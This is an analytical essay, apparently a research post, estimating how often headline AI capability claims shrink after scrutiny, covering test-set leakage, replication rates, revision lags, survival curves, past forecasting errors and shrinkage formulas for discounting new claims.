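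With the values from one of their simulations (A = 0.78, α = −1.24, β = −0.76, ζ = 0.45 and c = 0.5), suppose that teams publish only results above 80%:

| People in the study | True accuracy | Average accuracy measured | Average accuracy published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 72% | 78% | 85% |
| 1,000 | 77% | 79% | 81% |

In this example, published accuracy falls by four points even though true accuracy rises by five. In the small studies, fitting the test set too closely adds about six points to published accuracy and selective publication adds another seven, and both can happen without anyone being dishonest.

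Saidi and colleagues reversed this reasoning to estimate the true limit A from published results, then compared their estimates with later, larger studies. For detecting Alzheimer's disease from scans, they estimated 88% (95% confidence interval 84% to 96%), and a study of more than 85,000 scans reported 91%. For schizophrenia they estimated 73% (70% to 81%), and a study of 1,100 people reported 80%. For autism they estimated 87% (80% to 93%), but a study of about 1,000 people reported only 75%. They suggest that the autism study could have used a better model, but their correction may also have been too small. Since one of the three estimates clearly missed, the method gives better evidence that small studies exaggerate than of how much they exaggerate.

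Experiments can measure inflation more directly. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) deliberately added five kinds of leakage, then compared each model's score with and without the leak. The 600 comparisons covered eight small datasets and three older types of model.

| Kind of leakage | Average change in AUC |
|---|---|
| Replacing each category with its average outcome, calculated with the test answers included | +2.42 points |
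| Choosing the most useful inputs with the help of the test answers | +1.93 points |
| Copying a fifth of the test cases into the training data | +1.52 points |
| Rescaling the inputs with averages that include the test cases | −0.01 points |
| Filling in missing values with medians that include the test cases | −0.11 points |

The first three leaks gave the model information about the test answers. The other two revealed only the test inputs and made almost no difference to the results. A survey would count all five as flaws, so it can find a high flaw rate even when results are barely inflated.

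The averages also hide large differences. The leak that added 2.42 points on average added 9.79 on one dataset and almost nothing on another, where the score without the leak was already close to perfect. The leak added the most when categories were small, because each test answer then had more effect on its category's average. It added 5.87 points with about two cases per category and 0.61 with fifty.

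Sharma warns that leakage in real projects can inflate scores much more. In the civil-war papers it raised AUC by up to 13 points, and Epic's first sepsis model lost 25 points when researchers left out its late predictions. The experiment also did not cover language models that have seen test questions in training. Forecasters therefore need to ask what the leaked information revealed, rather than subtract a standard two points.

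### A comparison with medicine

Medical researchers have followed famous claims for longer. Ioannidis (2005), in *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research*, took 49 studies of treatments or prevention, each with more than 1,000 citations, and looked for later studies that were larger or better designed. Of the 49, 45 had claimed that a treatment worked:

| What later studies showed | Number of the 45 claims |
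|---|---|
| The treatment did not work | 7 (16%) |
| The benefit was much smaller, short-lived or limited to fewer people | 7 (16%) |
| The result held | 20 (44%) |
| No suitable later study existed | 11 (24%) |

Of the 45 claims, 14 shrank, which is 31% of the total and 41% of the 34 that anyone had tested. Five of the six claims from non-randomised studies shrank, compared with nine of the 39 from randomised trials. Five in six isn't a good guess for AI, even though most AI benchmark results have no equivalent of random assignment, because the faults are different and six studies are very few.

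Ioannidis also examined 49 less famous studies from the same journals and years. Others had tested 30 of their positive claims, and ten of those shrank, similar to the share among the famous studies. Fame therefore did not seem to make a medical claim less reliable, although the samples are too small to rule out a moderate difference.

A 2024 update, *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* by Gonçalves da Costa, Neves and Amaral, identified 89 highly cited studies, of which only 24 had a suitable replication. Four of the 24 (17%) did not hold up, compared with 41% in the earlier review, and on average the original effects were no larger than the later ones. Medical research may have improved, for example because researchers now often have to register their plans in advance. But the two reviews also used different rules for what counts as a successful replication,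 so their rates are not directly comparable.

Only 24 of the 89 claims in the update (27%) had been tested, so the share that would shrink under scrutiny is almost unknown. It could be anywhere from 4%, if all 65 untested claims would hold up, to 78%, if none would. Headline AI claims may be checked more often, because outsiders can often test a model in an afternoon, but nobody has counted how many are checked.

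### How long revisions take

The table gives the time from each claim to the first strong public evidence against it. This lag is approximate where only the years are known. The last column shows whether the score itself, its meaning, or the credit due to the new method shrank. The one case not discussed earlier is a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature*, which had more than 600 citations by the time someone found leakage in 2023, according to AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*.

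| Claim | Made | Revised | Lag | What shrank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex models predict civil wars better | 2016–2019 | 2022 | 3–6 years | Credit |
| A program identifies viewed objects from EEG | 2017 | 2018 | 1 year | Score |
| Microsoft's translations match human ones | March 2018 | 2018 | Months | Meaning |
| A neural network predicts aftershocks best | 2018 | 2019 | 1 year | Credit |
| Epic's first model predicts sepsis | 2018 | 2021 | 3 years | Score |
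| The cancer paper in *Nature* | 2020 | 2023 | 3 years | Score |
| Google's method improves chip layouts | 2021 | 2023 | 2 years | Credit (disputed) |
| SWE-bench Verified measures coding ability | 2024 | 2026 | 1–2 years | Meaning |
| FiveThirtyNine forecasts as well as a crowd | September 2024 | September 2024 | Days | Score |
| o3 sets a record on FrontierMath | December 2024 | April 2025 | 4 months | Score |
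| A brain-like hierarchy explains HRM's score | June 2025 | August 2025 | 2 months | Credit |
| GPT-5 solves ten open Erdős problems | October 2025 | October 2025 | Days | Meaning |
| OpenAI probably solves six First Proof problems | February 14, 2026 | February 20, 2026 | 6 days | Score |

Claims seem to shrink much sooner than they used to. The seven made by 2021 took a median of two years. Of the six made since 2024, three shrank within days and only one took more than four months.

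But a claim from 2025 can't yet have a lag of three years. If some 2025 claims shrink in 2028, they are missing from the table now, and the recent lags look shorter than they will eventually be.

The cases also needed different kinds of checks. People could challenge the three fastest cases by searching for old papers, running published code or reading a proof, but testing Epic's model required a hospital's patient records. The fairest comparison in the table may be between the EEG program and HRM, since both required outsiders to run new experiments. The lag fell from a year to two months, but this is only one pair. Quick criticism is also not new, since Jia and Liang had published their evidence before the SQuAD headlines.

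People probably now find faults faster in claims that anyone can check online. There is no similar evidence for claims that need a trial in a hospital or workplace.

### Claims that are missing from the table

The table includes only claims that shrank, so it would look much the same whether 10% or 90% of all claims had shrunk. It leaves out OpenAI's unit-distance proof, which held up under scrutiny, and every inflated claim that nobody has checked.

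This kind of selection can also make one field look worse than another. Suppose developers make 100 claims about coding and 100 about medicine, and 30 in each group would shrink under a proper check. Outsiders check 80 coding claims, because they can download the code, but only 10 medical ones, choosing at random within each group. They will find about 24 coding claims that shrink and three medical ones. Coding claims will seem eight times as likely to shrink, although the true rates are equal.

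Recent claims have also had less time to be scrutinized, a separate problem that statisticians call censoring. When a medical trial ends with some patients still alive, researchers know those patients survived at least that long, but not how much longer they will live. *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (Raff, 2020) applied the same idea to the papers from the 2019 study. It treated a failed attempt to reproduce a paper as one that might still succeed with more work, instead of calling the paper irreproducible.

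A survival curve uses each claim for as long as people have followed it. Suppose researchers follow ten headline claims. Four shrink, after 2, 6, 12 and 24 months. The other six have not shrunk, but are of different ages: 3, 3, 9, 18, 30 and 36 months. Each time a claim shrinks, the researchers calculate the share of the claims still under observation that survived that moment. They then multiply these shares together:

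S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

Here n is the number of unrevised claims still under observation just before each revision, d is the number revised at that point, and the product covers all revisions up to time t.

| Months after the claim | Under observation | Revised | Estimated share still standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 = 90% |
| 6 | 7 | 1 | 90% × 6/7 = 77% |
| 12 | 5 | 1 | 77% × 4/5 = 62% |
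| 24 | 3 | 1 | 62% × 2/3 = 41% |

Four of the ten claims have shrunk so far, but the survival curve estimates that 59% of claims shrink within two years, because it allows for claims that have not yet had two years to shrink. At six months, only seven claims are still under observation, because one has shrunk and two are just three months old. With ten claims, the estimate is very uncertain, and the curve's last step depends on only three of them.

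The method assumes that newer claims will shrink at the same rate as older ones did at the same age. This could be wrong if critics have become faster, or if people lose interest in a claim once a better model appears. In the second case, a claim may stay unrevised only because nobody checks it. A survival curve also can't correct for selection, so the researchers have to choose the ten claims before anyone knows which will shrink.

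### Rough ranges for different claims

The ranges below are judgement-based estimates of the chance that a headline claim would shrink substantially if competent outsiders checked it thoroughly. A claim shrinks substantially if it keeps less than three quarters of its margin over a sensible floor, or if people have to withdraw a central part of what they had inferred from it.

| Type of claim | Chance of shrinking | Main reason for the range |
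|---|---|---|
| A leading model's score on new or well-guarded questions | 10–25% | Leading models lost little on new arithmetic problems, and Kaggle's hidden scores were close to its public ones |
| A score on an old public benchmark | 30–60% | Audits found both remembered answers and faulty tasks |
| A new method beats older ones | 50–80% | 60 of 76 papers on fluid-related equations had weak baselines |
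| AI matches or beats people | 40–70% | Several comparisons depended on who the people were or what they could use |
| A system does as well in real use as in its developer's tests | 40–75% | Epic's first model shrank, but the accuracy of its second held up |
| AI has solved an open problem, before outside experts have checked | 40–80% | Many correct answers to Erdős problems were old or missed the point |
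| A theorem is true, with a computer-checked proof of a short, standard statement | Under 2% | The checker tests every step, so the main risk is a mistake in the statement |

The ranges are wide because the evidence behind them mixes flaw rates, reversal rates and famous cases. For example, the 60 weak baselines give a flaw rate. Reruns by the same researchers come closer to giving a reversal rate, but they cover only ten papers. The 50% to 80% range allows for other fields being somewhat better. The last row doesn't cover claims about novelty or credit, which are much more likely to need revision.

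### The study that would replace these guesses

To measure the rates properly, researchers would have to choose claims as developers make them. For a year, they could collect every capability claim in the launch announcements of a fixed list of companies and every AI result that a fixed list of newspapers reports. Before any criticism appeared, they would record the score for each claim, the ability that people inferred from it, the floor and the result that would count as shrinkage.

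They would then draw a random sample from each type of claim and check it using a method chosen in advance, such as new questions, a properly tuned older method or an audit of the grader. The sample should be random because critics tend to check claims that already look suspicious. The researchers would publish the checks that found nothing wrong, and separately list the claims they couldn't test because a company would not give them access. They would also follow the claims outside the sample for at least three years to measure how often and how quickly other people audit them.

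The study would need to be large. If the true rate were 40%, a random sample of 200 claims would estimate it to within about seven percentage points, with 95% confidence. With only 30 claims of one type, the margin would be about 18 points, and getting it below ten would take about 100 claims of that type. Raff's 255 reproduction attempts took eight years, so a study on this scale would probably need several teams.

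## How forecasters can discount a new capability claim

Past forecasts of AI results have more often been too low than too high. This suggests that forecasters would be wrong to take a fixed amount off every new capability claim and expect slower progress in general, even though so many claims shrink.

### Forecasts and results

In 2022, the organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 experts and superforecasters to predict, among many other things, AI scores on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (academic knowledge) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). They also asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that people had assigned to what later happened:

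| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Leaked questions may explain a little of the surprise on the three benchmarks, but not the olympiad result, because the olympiad problems were new. The forecasters weren't cautious about all technology. Their median forecasts for the cost of green hydrogen in 2024 were $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram, but the actual cost was $7.50.

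The researcher Jacob Steinhardt found the same pattern in an experiment from 2021 to 2023. Scores on benchmarks such as MATH fell in the far upper tail of people's predictions, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). By the second year, the machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low.

Whether people guess too high or too low depends on what they are forecasting. Open Philanthropy (2023) analysed 69 resolved Metaculus questions about AI and found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. It found no sign of bias when it pooled all the questions.

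A survey for 2025 went better. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected forecasts from 421 people, many of them in the early years of AI careers and expecting very fast progress. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| | When people forecast | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55%, or 72% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
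| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasts were roughly right on most benchmarks but much too low on revenue. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure, since the companies were already earning about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024. But many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, which would still have been too low.

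The one clear overestimate was for SWE-bench Verified, where the median forecast was 88%. Forecasting a score also involves judging how good the test is. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions were holding scores down, citing error estimates of 5% to 10%, but the flaws that OpenAI's audit found could have capped fair scores at 83.6%.

In 2026, forecasts were too low again. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports predicting a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, more than most fellow panelists expected. AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. Experts and superforecasters also predicted METR's "80% time horizon", which is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model completes 80% of the time. In a survey that closed on May 11, their median forecasts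 for the end of the year were 3.4 and 3.5 hours, respectively. METR had already reported 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

Some people did expect AI to progress faster than it has. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, described extremely fast progress. In early 2026, the group estimated that real progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's speed (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026), and by August it had raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. Todd also found AI company leaders slightly too optimistic, and suggests that what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

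Forecasters who adjust for last year's errors can end up wrong in the opposite direction. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, overestimated most benchmark results for 2025, then made ten predictions for 2026. Cotra's August 2026 review of those predictions, *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence), found that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than expected, with mathematics furthest ahead.

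A blanket discount on progress would therefore have made many of these forecasts worse. Forecasters can discount a claim without discounting the trend, as OpenAI's o3 result on FrontierMath shows. OpenAI reported about 25% in December 2024, while Epoch AI's own highest score for o3 was about 19%, so some discount was justified. But dismissing the result would have led to a bad forecast, because the best score more than doubled within a year. Even the inflated claim made forecasts more accurate. The survey's median forecast for the end of 2025 was about 30% below the eventual result before the o3 announcement and about 10% above it afterwards.

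### Shrinking a claim towards the trend

Developers announce their best results, so the winner's curse affects most headline claims. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (van Zwet and Cator, 2020) proves that if people look only at results above some threshold, those results overstate the truth on average. The overstatement grows as the measurements get noisier and as the threshold rises. In medicine, a trial of typical statistical power that finds a significant effect exaggerates it by a factor of about 2.9 on average, according to *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020). A single result may still be close to the truth, as *A reckless guide to P-values* (2019) points out, so a discount corrects the average error, not the error in each result.

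The standard correction is shrinkage, which moves a surprising result part of the way back towards what people expected beforehand:

estimate = trend + w × (claim − trend)

Here the trend is the score that earlier progress would predict, and w is the weight on the new claim, between 0 and 1. The weight depends on how far true results usually fall from the trend (standard deviation τ) and how far claims like this one usually fall from the true result (standard deviation σ).

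To find the best weight, write the claim as the truth plus noise. The error of the estimate is then w × noise − (1 − w) × (truth − trend). If the noise is unrelated to the truth, the average squared error is

w²σ² + (1 − w)²τ²

This is smallest when wσ² = (1 − w)τ², which gives

w = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)

Suppose the trend predicts a score of 66, true results usually fall within about 6 points of the trend (τ = 6), and a developer announces 80. If nobody has audited the claim and σ is 8, the weight is 36 ÷ 100, or 0.36, and the estimate is 66 + 0.36 × 14, or 71.0. If a good audit has reduced σ to 3, the weight is 36 ÷ 45, or 0.8, and the estimate rises to 77.2.

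If the errors follow a bell curve, the 95% range for the estimates is about 62 to 80 for the unaudited claim and 72 to 82 for the audited one, so the developer's figure of 80 could be right in either case.

If many models have true scores spread around 66 and each takes the same noisy test, the models that score 80 will include some excellent ones and many good ones that were lucky, and their true scores will average 71. Because 71 is already the average for models that scored 80, it needs no further correction when people notice those models only because of their high scores. Van Zwet and Cator proved a version of this. When they raised the threshold, the raw results became more misleading, but the average error of the shrunken estimates disappeared. Their proof assumes that researchers have the right value of τ.

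There is an exception when a developer tests one model many times and reports the best run. If individual runs vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of ten will be about 4.6 points above the model's average. A forecaster who wants to estimate typical performance should subtract that 4.6 before applying the formula.

Under the formula, forecasters who distrust a trend should give more weight to a claim that breaks it. If progress may have sped up, true results could be further from the old trend, so τ should be larger. With τ = 12 and σ = 8, the weight on the unaudited claim rises from 0.36 to 0.69, and the estimate from 71.0 to 75.7. Todd describes giving too little weight to a similar break from trend in early 2025. It was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so Todd often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress stayed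 on the new one.

Todd had also failed to appreciate that, when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who draws a straight line through low scores on an ordinary scale will therefore expect too little progress. Scores near 100% need a different scale because they have little room left to rise.

### Estimating the noise and the bias

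A forecaster can estimate τ by comparing past results with what the trend had predicted. The value of τ differs a lot between subjects. In the AI Digest survey, people could give ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. These ranges contained the result 70% to 87% of the time for the five benchmarks but only 58% of the time for revenue, so people were far too confident about revenue.

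For σ, the smallest possible value comes from the number of questions. A model with a true success rate of 80% will have a standard error of 4 points on 100 questions and about 2 points on 400. Prompts, settings and random seeds add more variation, as do mistakes by the grader. If these errors are unrelated, their squares add up:

| Source of error | Unaudited claim | Audited claim |
|---|---|---|
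| Number of questions | 4 points (100 questions) | 2 points (400 questions) |
| Prompts, settings and seeds | 5 points | 1.5 points |
| Grader and other differences between testers | 5 points | 1.5 points |
| Combined (σ) | about 8 points | about 3 points |

The figures for settings and graders are only illustrations. A forecaster can set σ better by collecting a developer's past claims, finding the scores that outsiders later measured for the same models, and calculating how much the differences vary. If the developer's scores are higher on average, the forecaster should subtract that average difference, or bias, from the next claim.

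Bias needs its own correction because the formula assumes that errors are as likely to lower a score as to raise it, and a leaked test nearly always raises it. Adding questions won't fix this and can make the estimate worse, because σ falls and the weight on the claim approaches 1, which moves the estimate toward the inflated score.

If a test has leaked, the forecaster should first subtract the likely inflation from the claimed score, then increase σ to allow for uncertainty about the inflation. For the language model Soofi S, contamination could have added anything from nothing to about 11 points on a science test. If the claim of 80 had the same problem, and every value in that range were equally likely, the average inflation would be 5.5 points, reducing the claim to 74.5. A range of 11 points has a standard deviation of about 3.2, so an audited σ of 3 would become √(3² + 3.2²), or about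 4.4. The weight on the claim would fall to 0.65 and the estimate would be 71.6, compared with 77.2 without the leak.

### What each check secures

An audit reduces the discount only for the part of the claim that it tested.

| Check | What it secures | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen questions | The model didn't score well by remembering these answers | The new questions may be easier or harder, and may allow the same shortcuts |
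| Independent grading | The score reflects correct answers | The model may have seen the questions, or the test may measure something else |
| Strong baseline | The new method deserves credit for the gain | The gain may be too small to matter in use |
| Field trial | People benefited in that setting | Other users, other places and newer models may give different results |
| Formal proof | The theorem follows from the stated axioms and definitions | The statement may not mean what people think, and the result may be old or need more human help than it seems |

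Several checks of the same kind provide less evidence than they appear to. Five teams could confirm a model's score on five sets of new questions without anyone testing whether an older method would have done as well. A claim that a new method is useful needs at least a field trial and a comparison with a strong baseline, and good results from one can't make up for the lack of the other.

Doubts about a field trial can be large enough to change a forecast. The AI Futures Project wanted to estimate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. METR's later trial suggested that developers worked between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast with AI, but METR thought this was too low because enthusiasts had stayed away. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speedup at about four times on average. That is probably too high, since people overestimate such gains and the staff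 work for the company that makes the tool. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project settled on a factor of two. This is a reasonable guess between two sources with opposite biases, but nobody has measured the size of either bias, and the trial and the survey covered different kinds of programmer.

### Three different forecasts

"Will AI be able to do this by 2028?" can mean at least three things: whether a company will announce the result, whether the result will survive a year of scrutiny, or whether it will change what people do at work. These outcomes can have very different probabilities, and the wording of the question determines which one people are forecasting.

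*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with several Lean programs the day after Levent Alpöge announced it. But the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has not paid. *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that the institute's rules also require mathematicians to understand and broadly accept the proof. A forecasting question about whether the hypothesis had been proved correctly could therefore have resolved within a day, while one about the prize could stay open for years.

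The Riemann hypothesis is one of Clay's seven Millennium Prize problems, which have been a popular subject for forecasts. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) asks when an AI system "operating independently" will solve one and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. The median answer, from only 17 forecasters, was December 2035. Alpöge guided Claude, so the Riemann proof might not count even after a journal publishes it. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarks that forecasters "still had Riemann at 2035 one week earlier". If that figure came from a question with similar rules, the forecasters were less wrong than the remark suggests.

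Strict wording doesn't excuse every forecast, though. According to Todd, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate in December 2024 of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem of this kind. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that its median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040 to an easier version, in which AI only had to solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one.

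Suppose someone asks, "Will AI diagnose patients better than doctors by the end of 2027?" The question doesn't specify which doctors, which patients or who decides. It could become any of these:

| Forecast | Rewritten question | Who settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | By the end of 2027, will an AI company report that its system diagnosed more cases correctly than a group of at least 20 doctors? | The company's report |
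| Survival | Within a year of that report, will a team without company funding test the same system on at least 200 unpublished cases, against doctors who can use reference works, and find that it still wins? | The outside team's paper |
| Change in practice | By the end of 2029, will a randomised trial in at least three hospitals find that patients get the right diagnosis more often when their doctors use the system? | The trial's published results |

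Microsoft's 2025 study of 21 doctors would already satisfy the announcement question, unless the question excluded earlier reports. The survival question needs a rule for what happens if nobody runs the test. Resolving it as "no" would make forecasters predict both whether the system is good and whether anyone will test it. It would be cleaner to cancel the question if nobody runs the test, and to ask separately whether an outside test will take place.

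A forecaster might give a claim a 95% chance of being announced, a 50% chance of surviving scrutiny if it is announced, and a 20% chance of changing practice if it survives. The chance of all three is then 9.5%. But practice can also change before anyone has confirmed a claim. Hundreds of hospitals were using Epic's first sepsis model before outsiders showed how inaccurate it was.

Practical change also faces obstacles. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a superforecaster compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges, because technologies such as self-driving cars need approval in one city after another. Cotra's predictions partly fit this view. By August 2026, AI was far ahead of expectations in mathematics, but nobody had reported an AI system organising a whole wedding. Revenue fits less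 well, since it has grown faster than most forecasters expected. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that they had passed $100 billion by July.

### Rules that go wrong

A forecasting question that counts only the best score can build in the winner's curse. In late 2025, experts predicted the best score any model would reach by the end of 2026 on the hardest part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. Their median forecast was 14%. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The test regularly gets new problems, but later scores could only raise the result used to resolve the question.

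A reader of the survey pointed out that this part of the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, but together they had solved three different problems. The experts' forecasts were clearly too low, but the highest of many scores on 15 problems reflects luck as well as ability. An average over several sets of problems would have measured ability better.

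Who provides the answer also matters. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were in four categories. OpenAI then removed one of them, persuasion, from its safety framework, so the question about persuasion had no answer. For FrontierMath, the survey gave people OpenAI's score for o3 as the starting point but used Epoch AI's scores to settle the question. Epoch AI's scores are often somewhat lower, so part of the change people had to predict came from switching testers.

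Other forecasting questions fail because people can read them differently. Cotra had predicted that AI would probably not be able to write a paper from scratch that a top mathematics or computer science journal could publish. By August 2026, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open problems with formally checked proofs, and Cotra, who had mostly been thinking about the mathematics, was ready to call the prediction wrong. Several people objected that AI still couldn't explain its results well enough to write the paper.

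Even careful organisations can misreport what a forecast measures. The Forecasting Research Institute once asked its panel what percentage of panellists would later say that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. It first reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. But a panellist could be certain that 30% of the panel would choose "rapid" without believing that rapid progress had a 30% chance. The institute corrected its report after readers complained, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

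Flawed forecasting questions and wrongly decided answers are common enough to matter. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), expert forecasters reviewed 149 questions that an AI system had written. They rejected 12 as ambiguous or otherwise flawed and had milder objections to another 25. An expert also checked 100 answers that the system had decided automatically and found four errors.

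A prediction can miss its deadline and still come true later. The annual State of AI Report (2026) has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, and it attributes the misses more to timing than direction. In 2023, for example, it predicted that within a year someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model. That had not happened by the deadline, but it did later. Forecasters can record their uncertainty about timing by giving probabilities for several dates instead of one.

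### What silence means

After a month without criticism, a claim may seem safer. How much safer depends on whether anyone has been checking. Let p be the chance that the claim has a serious fault, and q the chance that somebody would have exposed such a fault by now. If critics never overturn a sound claim by mistake, the chance of a fault after a period of silence is

p × (1 − q) ÷ (1 − p × q)

Suppose the chance of a serious fault was 40% on the day of the announcement:

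| After one month | q | Chance of a serious fault |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody has been able to check | 5% | 39% |
| Several groups are checking, and none has reported a fault | 70% | 17% |
| An outside team reports that a thorough check found nothing | 95% | 3% |

A lack of reported problems removes more than half of the doubt about a claim when auditors are active, but almost none when they are not. A published check that found no problems is better evidence than a lack of reports, even when auditors are active, because readers can see what the team did.

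Past delays give a rough idea of q. Critics found the problems with the FiveThirtyNine forecasting bot within days but took three years to find those with Epic's sepsis model, so a month without criticism of Epic's model was very weak evidence that it worked as claimed. A forecaster can check whether the code and data are public, whether any group has announced a test, and whether there are people with both the skill and a reason to examine the claim.

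Each additional month without a reported fault also adds less evidence that a claim is sound. If active auditors would find 70% of serious faults in the first month and 80% within six months, and they report none, the chance of a serious fault falls from 40% to 17% after the first month but only to 12% after the sixth. The remaining faults are ones these auditors are bad at finding.

The Riemann proof earned trust much faster. Two days after the announcement, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that it made sense to assume, tentatively, that the proof was right. Some experts were already convinced because they had run the formal proof through checking programs themselves. If Alpöge had released only the written explanation, which ran to more than 250,000 pages, two days without an objection would have been almost no evidence that the proof was right.

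### Discounting claims of failure

The same formula works for claims that AI can't do something. Suppose a paper reports that a year-old model scored 45 on a test, 10 points below the trend when the model was released. If σ is 8 because the prompt may have been poor or the grader too strict, and τ is 6, the weight is again 0.36, so the best estimate of the true shortfall is 3.6 points. If the trend has since risen from 55 to 66, a forecaster should expect a leading model to score about 62 today, rather than the 45 reported in the paper.

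Forecasters need to compare a score with the trend at the time of the test, because an old model's score will nearly always look like a failure beside today's trend. If the test included impossible questions or the model's output limit was too low, the score is also biased downward, and the forecaster should add back the likely loss before shrinking the score toward the trend.

When someone claims that AI can't do a task, a lack of reported successes afterwards is good evidence for the claim only if a success would probably have been reported. One of Cotra's predictions concerns an AI system that could organise a 100-guest wedding by itself. Such a system would be worth a lot of money, and Cotra expected to hear about the first one, so the lack of any report suggests that AI can't yet do it. Cotra also looked for an AI system that had organised a child's birthday party and found no clear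 case. But parents have little reason to publish how they planned a party, so AI may already have organised one without anyone outside the family hearing about it.
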